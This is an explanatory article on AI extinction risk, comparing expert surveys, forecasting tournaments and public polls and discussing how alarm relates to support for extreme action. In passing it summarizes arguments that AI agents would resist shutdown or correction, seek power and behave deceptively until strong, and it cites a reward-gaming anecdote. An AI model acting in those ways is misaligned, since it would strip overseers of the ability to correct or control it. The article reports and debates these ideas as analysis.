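# Knowledge of AI extinction risk, public alarm and support for extreme action

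## What do "knowledge", "risk" and "extreme action" mean in this debate?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The best-known public expression of this worry is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) came out. The organizers kept the statement short to open up discussion. It is easy to sign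 but hard to interpret because it contains no probability, date or policy.

People disagree about what causes alarm over AI extinction risk. Some think it comes from understanding the arguments, and that calm people mostly haven't read them. Others think it comes from films and headlines, and fades with real knowledge of the technology. People also disagree about what alarm leads to. Both disputes are hard to settle as long as people use each of the terms "knowledge", "risk" and "extreme action" to mean several things.

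### The argument and the objections

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lays out roughly the following argument for extinction risk from AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world. It is hard to align such an agent, meaning to give it the goals its makers intend, and harder still to be sure of success before releasing it. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Whatever an agent's goals are, staying in operation and gaining resources will usually help, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. A badly aligned agent would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and one with superhuman abilities might permanently succeed. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious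 or to hate anyone.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the weak point in the power-seeking argument is the step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks its leading defenders have not shown that agents would do this. He grants that training often produces slightly wrong goals, as when an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that such cases scale up to catastrophe, since language models understand what people mean far better than those simple systems did.

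Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on more practical grounds in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with anything important. They acknowledge the standard reply, that a clever system could behave well until it had enough power, but regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responds to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes, among other things, that people can keep advanced AI under control without aligning it.

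The debate remains unresolved. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in instrumental convergence and thinks it is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that extreme confidence in either direction is hard to justify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites her conclusion.

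### What a probability of doom measures

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this, based on evidence from before December 2025.

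Small changes in a survey question matter for the same reason. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees at a Harvard book talk for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They took the wording from an earlier survey of AI researchers, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high probability in their survey and a low one in the original.

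Even with one fixed question, people who disagree only mildly about the reasoning can end up far apart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, breaks it into six premises about the period up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to do so.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
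- Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
- That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of the six premises conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of the six estimates. If a person gives every premise 95%, the product is about 74%. At 80% each it is about 26%, and at 60% each it is under 5%.

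Hinton, who has put his own p(doom) at 10–20%, told CNN that people who give estimates like this are "just giving you their gut feeling". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that insurers can price car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but that no comparable record or model exists for AI catastrophe. This is a serious objection to using p(doom) to set policy, but it matters less in a study of alarm, where the aim is to measure gut feeling.

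Surveys summarize many such answers in one or two numbers, and the choice of number can change the impression readers get. Suppose nine people say 1% and one says 90%. The median, the midpoint of the ten answers when they are put in order, is 1%. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 9.9%. Both are correct, but only the median describes the typical person, because one person's answer accounts for nearly all of the mean.

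A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the same ten people also rate their knowledge of AI from 1 to 5. The worried one picks 5, and the rest split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between knowledge and alarm is then high, at about 0.76, but it depends entirely on the worried person, since the other nine all said 1% whatever their knowledge. Small samples are prone to this problem. In large samples, the usual problem is that a correlation is real but weak. An *r* of 0.2, for example, means that one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

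A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Reading about AI risk might frighten people, or frightened people might read more about it. There may also be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people studied differ from the people one wants to know about. The audience at a weekday evening talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a fairly clear example of such a group.

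### Who counts as knowing about AI

"Expertise" can mean at least three things in this debate. Technical expertise is knowledge of machine learning gained through research or engineering. Risk-argument knowledge is familiarity with the reasoning and concepts behind claims of catastrophe, and with the objections to them. Forecasting skill is a record of accurate predictions on any subject.

A person can easily have one without the others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 2% had never heard of logistic regression, a basic statistical method, or knew only its name, compared with 63% for the AI safety term instrumental convergence. Just 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The safety researchers, about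 one in eleven of the sample, tended to be weaker on the harder machine-learning terms. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages may not hold for AI researchers and engineers in general, but the low response rate alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Knowing the terms is an imperfect measure of knowing the ideas, though. About half of Field's respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but most of them didn't know the term. People can also know an argument without accepting it. Thorstad knows the arguments for AI risk as well as almost anyone, and uses that knowledge to criticize them.

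Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others subject experts, to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction itself, and the groups' short-run records give little reason to prefer one group's long-run forecasts to the other's.

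An easy way to find out what people know is to ask them, as Field did and as Kestin and Soares did. Ten of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares analyzed rated their prior exposure to the risk arguments at "expert level". The two researchers concede that such ratings may not match objective knowledge.

Self-rated knowledge of AI appears to be a poor measure of actual knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that gave German-speaking adults both a self-rating questionnaire about AI and a test with right and wrong answers. The correlation between the two was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true correlation may well be zero. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research program and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. One of the three provides stronger evidence on its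 own. It used the 51-question test introduced in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus et al., 2025). Scores on that test correlated at 0.58 with scores on another objective test but at only 0.04 with self-ratings, which indicates that the test measured something real and that self-ratings barely reflected it.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found a low correlation between self-ratings and test scores. Their sample was 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers, who rated themselves on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions. Some overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so lowering every self-rating by the same amount would not correct the errors.

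These tests cover general AI literacy, such as how the systems work and how to use them sensibly. They don't cover arguments about extinction, and self-ratings might be a better measure of how well people know those. Still, when a survey shows that people who call themselves well informed are more worried than others, or less, the result could partly reflect confidence or interest in the subject.

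### From agreement to violence

The things a worried person might support or do form a rough ladder:

- agreeing that the risk should be a priority, as the 2023 signatories did
- supporting regulation, for example compulsory safety testing
- supporting a pause in AI development, or a ban on some of it
- supporting emergency state powers, such as martial law or a wartime share of the national budget
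- personal activism within the law, from donating money to marching
- law-breaking protest, such as blocking the entrance to a company's offices
- violence against people, with sabotage of equipment a little short of it

"Extreme action" loosely means any step far outside normal politics. It covers both martial law, which a government may impose lawfully, and a bombing, which is a crime, so the phrase is nearly useless until the speaker specifies which kind of action they mean.

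The list runs only roughly from mild to extreme, because it mixes two kinds of item. The items up to and including emergency powers are about what a person thinks society or the state should do, and agreeing with them takes no effort or sacrifice. The later items are about what people do themselves, which means giving up some time, money or liberty. Many peaceful marchers would be appalled by martial law, and someone who supports it might be appalled by a sit-in.

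For that reason, a finding about one rung is weak evidence about another. The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement went on building advanced AI. Pollsters have since put the same statement to other groups. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither figure shows how many would accept a ban, let alone break a law to get one. Support for regulation doesn't require much alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, yet they favor transparency rules. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few hands because they expect the concentration of power to do harm of its own. Someone far more frightened than they are could oppose a ban for the same reason. Equally alarmed people can also act differently. In *Anthropic researcher resigns,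 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that when the researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about catastrophe, colleagues endorsed the warning and kept their jobs.

Two claims need testing. The first is that people who know more about the risk are more alarmed by it. The second is that people who are more alarmed support more extreme action. Even if both are true, knowledge may not lead to support for extreme action. If knowledge correlates with alarm at 0.3, and alarm correlates with support for extreme action at 0.3, the correlation between knowledge and support for extreme action could still be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. The best-informed people could be the most worried on average and also the least inclined to do anything drastic.

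## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

The most quoted expert estimate is a 5% chance of human extinction from AI or something about as bad. It comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Superforecasters have given an estimate more than ten times lower, and when AI researchers name what worries them most about AI, very few mention extinction.

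### The AI Impacts surveys

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and offered $50 for taking part in the survey. 2,778 people (15%) responded.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. In one, they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions at random, which differed in the stated cause and in whether there was a time limit.

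| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
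| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the question that 1,321 people saw, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The statement "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" therefore reports the median of a group that disagrees widely, and a headline using the mean of 16% would be equally accurate. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

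In the table, people asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI by any route. These answers are inconsistent as a group, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions of the question. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, with medians of 10% and 5%, so it probably isn't a fluke. Perhaps people find a catastrophe more believable once someone has told them how it would happen.

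Wording had an even larger effect on the forecasts of AI progress. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap of nearly 70 years, and they count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

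The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome has also been suspiciously stable, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that outdo humans at every task moved 13 years closer. The median didn't change and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, even though less time to prepare might be expected to mean more danger. The 5% may be partly a convention, a round number for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Another team's 2019 survey found a median of 2% when it offered the same five outcomes to 524 machine-learning researchers, according to the later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

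The 2023 answers may be a poor guide to what researchers think today. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ*, dated October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon". There is some sign that more researchers now want slower progress. In 2023, about 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the two surveys may have reached quite different people, and someone can want a slowdown without thinking extinction is likely.

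### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London objected to asking researchers for probabilities and asked about their worries instead. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024, offered no payment, and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team assigned each of the 3,718 answers to up to three categories.

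About 126 answers (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was also a more common worry than existential risk.

The 3.4% is a slightly narrow count. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and some answers in those categories come close to existential risk. One respondent feared that humans would eventually lose power as AI systems became more capable. The combined share is unclear because some answers fall into more than one category, but it is still a small minority.

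O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and worry mainly about how people will use it. But answers about a person's greatest worry are not enough to support that conclusion. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may regard a flood of fake news as certain, and might well pick the fake news if they can name only one worry.

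The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought this way. When 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh in order of extreme concern. 54% said that the alignment problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

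Both results can be true, but the combination is odd. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far worse than most of the harms the London respondents named. A researcher who estimates 5% but worries most about jobs either doesn't weigh harms by their size or doesn't put much trust in the estimate. Many researchers probably aren't very confident in their estimates.

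About half of the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in every area, is inevitable. Around 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable.

Experts don't agree when they can name several worries either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5%. But the question was about harm between 2025 and 2030, so an expert who expected a catastrophe in the 2040s had no reason to choose it.

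### Does the method inflate the 5%?

In January 2024, headlines about the AI Impacts survey mostly reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up the critics' view. They object to the wording of the survey's questions, its funding source, and the fact that 85% of researchers didn't reply.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a good deal of work on reducing AI risk. Another concern is that researchers who find the subject silly ignored the survey or gave up halfway.

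AI Impacts calculated that drop-outs can't have made much difference to the median answer, even if they were the least worried people. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If 100 people start and the five least worried leave, the median of the original 100 is at about the 47.5th percentile of the remaining answers. If another 5% skip the extinction question, and they are also the least worried, it is at about the 45th percentile. In the real data, the answer at both percentiles was still 5%.

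Many more people never started the survey than dropped out of it. AI Impacts' invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. People enthusiastic about AI safety were probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If those respondents had all given the highest answers, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is still 5%.

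AI Impacts' best evidence against this kind of bias is that respondents who had thought about the subject only a little, or very little, also gave a median of 5%. They can't have joined the survey out of alarm about extinction. But they had discussed the matter a few times at most, and some couldn't remember thinking about it at all, so the same evidence makes the 5% look more like a first guess.

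Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a somewhat higher median, 9%. A table in the preprint shows a far larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives a median of 5% for the same group on the same question, so the two tables can't both be right. The smaller difference is safer to use, though Grace and colleagues warn that worried people may think about the subject more.

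None of this rules out a moderate difference between the researchers who replied and those who didn't, and that could be enough to change the majority view. On the question that every respondent saw, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it less. If about 51% of the people who didn't reply would have given it less than 5%, then so would most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. A gap of nine percentage points between the two groups is easy to imagine. The claim that most AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more is therefore fragile, although a typical answer of 3% or 4% would still be cause for concern.

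AI Impacts looked for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the figure.

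The criticism about funding seems the weakest of the three. AI Impacts replies that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the survey to please the funder. The survey has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

The objection about wording is harder to dismiss, given the puzzle about loss of control. People who say 5% may really mean something tiny, and the organizers of a forecasting tournament got vastly lower answers from members of the public by changing the format of the question. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. This is reasonable, but AI Impacts also concedes that it doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment. It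 says there is some evidence that the extinction share is low, so headlines about AI wiping out humanity overstate what the respondents said.

AI Impacts has its own criticisms of the London survey, mainly that its response rate was only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The rates differ because they count different responses. Of the 7,595 people who started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. The London team also used 2023 data to describe the British public, so its comparisons between researchers and the public are rough.

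### Experts against superforecasters

Hadshar describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October. Participants argued in teams, with prize money at stake. The organizers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgment would lead to estimates both groups could accept.

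"They didn't" is how Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* sums up whether the two groups converged. Their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which Grace and colleagues list in the journal version of their paper, were far apart:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
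| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The superforecasters' median estimate is about 1 in 260, and the AI experts' is about 1 in 33. There were few AI experts, so their interval is wide and slightly overlaps the superforecasters'. There were only 15 general existential-risk experts, but their interval doesn't overlap the superforecasters'.

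A large gap remained after months of argument, which suggests that the groups weighed the same arguments differently, since by then each side had probably heard the other's reasons. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. This works well for elections and wars, but there is no record of a technology wiping out humanity. That could be a good reason for a very low estimate, or a sign that the method doesn't apply.

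The institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The average answer therefore depends heavily on people who don't build AI, and could be different with another mix of professions.

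Many of the panel's forecasts so far concern the speed of AI progress. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance that by 2030 AI will have reached a "rapid" scenario, with systems that can write prizewinning novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. A reader has argued that this summary misreports the responses. The figure isn't a p(doom), because someone can expect both very fast progress and a good outcome. The panel's main advantage is that researchers can ask its members the same question again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the first such comparison, with updated answers to a question from the summer of 2025. Repeating questions about catastrophe in the same way could show whether experts are becoming more alarmed, which one-off surveys of different people can't do.

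### Safety specialists and company insiders

People who work on AI risk full time tend to give higher estimates, though the surveys of them are small. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people. One reader compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates and ranked them roughly fourth highest. Respondents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its pessimism about AI, gave much higher estimates than the rest. In a sample this small, the number of people from one such organization can noticeably change the average.

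More recent evidence comes from people inside the AI companies, and almost none of it is survey data. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one senior researcher's estimate. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

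These warnings deserve attention even though they aren't survey data, because the people who gave them may have seen systems that outsiders haven't. But signatories choose to sign, and reporters seek out people with something alarming to say. A petition with 1,171 names doesn't show how many colleagues read it and disagreed, and it doesn't include a probability to compare with the 5%.

### Who counts as an expert?

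Much of the disagreement between these figures arises because different groups were asked. The median among people with technical expertise has been between 2% and 5% on most versions of the question, while among people with a record of good forecasting it was well under 1%. Specialists in existential risk would probably have given a higher figure than ordinary AI researchers if both groups had answered the same question. The specialists' figure in the tournament was nearly 5%, no higher than the AI researchers' in 2023, but it covered only literal extinction by 2100. The researchers' figure also covered permanent disempowerment, and in most cases had no deadline.

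Even within computer science, survey results depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. The journal version of the AI Impacts paper cites a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey that asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. The two results don't conflict, because people can call a catastrophe plausible without giving it any particular probability, and an optimist can still think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

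No group is neutral on this question. Specialists in AI risk were probably more worried than average before they became specialists, since people rarely devote a career to preventing a disaster they consider negligible. A survey of AI researchers will miss some of the people who left the field, or never entered it, out of fear of AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with answers a few months or years away. Comparing AI researchers with one another, as Field did, at least removes some of the differences between professions.

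## How does the public's estimate compare with the experts'?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This figure can't be compared directly with the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 to extinction or something about as bad, because 73% is a share of people and 5% is a probability. When researchers have asked both groups identical questions, the public has ranged from somewhat more worried than the experts to much less worried, depending on the question.

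### What pollsters have found

Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The phrase "threaten human survival" doesn't specify how AI would do this. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So many of the 73% may have been thinking of armies or terrorists using AI rather than AI that humans can't control.

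Two weeks earlier, the London pollster Public First had surveyed 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That adds up to 63%, the figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though other outlets rounded it up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, but that covers only random variation in who answers, not the effect of the wording, which is probably much larger.

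Some of this alarm may be second-hand. Public First polled people days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing. People who hear that a technology's builders are afraid of it have a fair reason to worry, even if they don't know any of the arguments about AI.

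A majority had given a similar answer well before that month, though. YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and Android Central lists the results. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes another poll, which the magazine The Argument ran among 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The answers vary a great deal:

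| What Americans gave their opinion on | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | November–December 2024 | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| AI will destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% at least a moderate risk |
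| Future AI systems could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Question wording is a simpler explanation than changing opinion for most of the variation across the three middle rows. The September warnings may well have moved some people, but for opinion to explain the figures, belief in an AI catastrophe would have had to halve in eight months and then more than double in three. "Destroy humanity", unlike "go extinct", can mean ruining human life as we know it. "Could" is easier to agree with than "will", and a respondent who wants to sound neither naive nor hysterical can choose "moderate". Registered voters also differ somewhat from adults in general, though hardly enough to explain a gap this size.

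People may also find it easy to agree with one dramatic statement after another. In the October 2025 poll, 60% thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help cure cancer and stop climate change, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. These add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have thought both likely. The two answers are consistent, since AI could do one and then the other, but few of these people can have had that sequence in mind.

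YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question since, which makes it possible to see a trend. YouGov later reported that concern had grown since March 2025. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, and concern among conservatives hadn't grown since 2023. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about AI risk.

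Other polls measure unease about AI more generally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, a much milder outcome than extinction. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Some of the 64% may fear for humanity, but a truck driver interviewed for the article was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also gives prominence to jobs, and describes a worry about AI that has been growing for years.

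Few pollsters ask the public for a number. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, three times the experts' 5%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The two figures differ because low answers cluster together while higher ones are spread out. For example, if 25 out of 100 people say 1% and the rest give answers scattered between 3% and 90%, 1% can be by far the most common answer even though the median is 15%.

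*British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), also by Rethink Priorities, surveyed about 1,500 adults in Great Britain in the summer of 2024. It asked them to name threats to humanity in their own words, without mentioning AI, which avoids suggesting a danger they had never considered. In an earlier study of this type, by the Existential Risk Observatory, only about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents brought up AI. These figures predate the warnings of 2026 and would probably be higher today. Still, they make it doubtful that many of the people who agree with a pollster's statement about extinction had been thinking about it before the poll.

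### Why poll results aren't probabilities

Even a very high share of people concerned about extinction from AI doesn't show that the public considers the risk higher than experts do. If everybody in a country gave it a 5% chance and was somewhat concerned about it, a poll would find that 100% of the public was concerned, but the public's median estimate would be 5%, the same as the AI researchers'.

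"Concern" also combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be very concerned because everyone they love would die, while someone who puts it at 50% but expects it in 300 years might not worry at all. YouGov's question about how concerned people are about "the possibility" can be read either way, and the answers don't show which reading a respondent had in mind.

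Asking how likely the outcome is removes this problem but creates another, because people attach very different numbers to the same words. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He remembers a New York Times podcast asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, and Khan answering that she had to be an optimist before putting it at around 15%. That is three times the median researcher's figure, even though she was trying to sound reassuring. A poll with verbal answers might have put her among the people who think extinction unlikely.

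The polls in the table have no deadline either, which can affect how people answer. Suppose a person believes that AI has a one in a thousand chance of wiping out humanity each year, for as long as there are people. The probability that it happens within *n* years is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 7% by 2100 and about 63% over a thousand years. The same person could call extinction unlikely if asked about this century, and likely if the question has no time limit. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause within the next millennium, 51% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely.

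Forecasters who have thought hard about AI show the same pattern. The institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and others skeptical, and had them study each other's arguments for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. Afterward, the worried group still put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at about 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including AI cutting the human population by half or more, the worried group's figure was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. Part of the change comes from adding the other disasters. Even so, two people whose estimates for this century differ by a factor of 250 might give the same answer to a poll question that asks whether AI will "destroy humanity" without giving a date.

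Grace and colleagues found that researchers' median estimate was 5% whether or not the question set a 100-year deadline. This could mean that researchers expect any catastrophe to come fairly soon, or that they paid little attention to the deadline. If they paid little attention to it, their figures have some of the same weaknesses as the public's.

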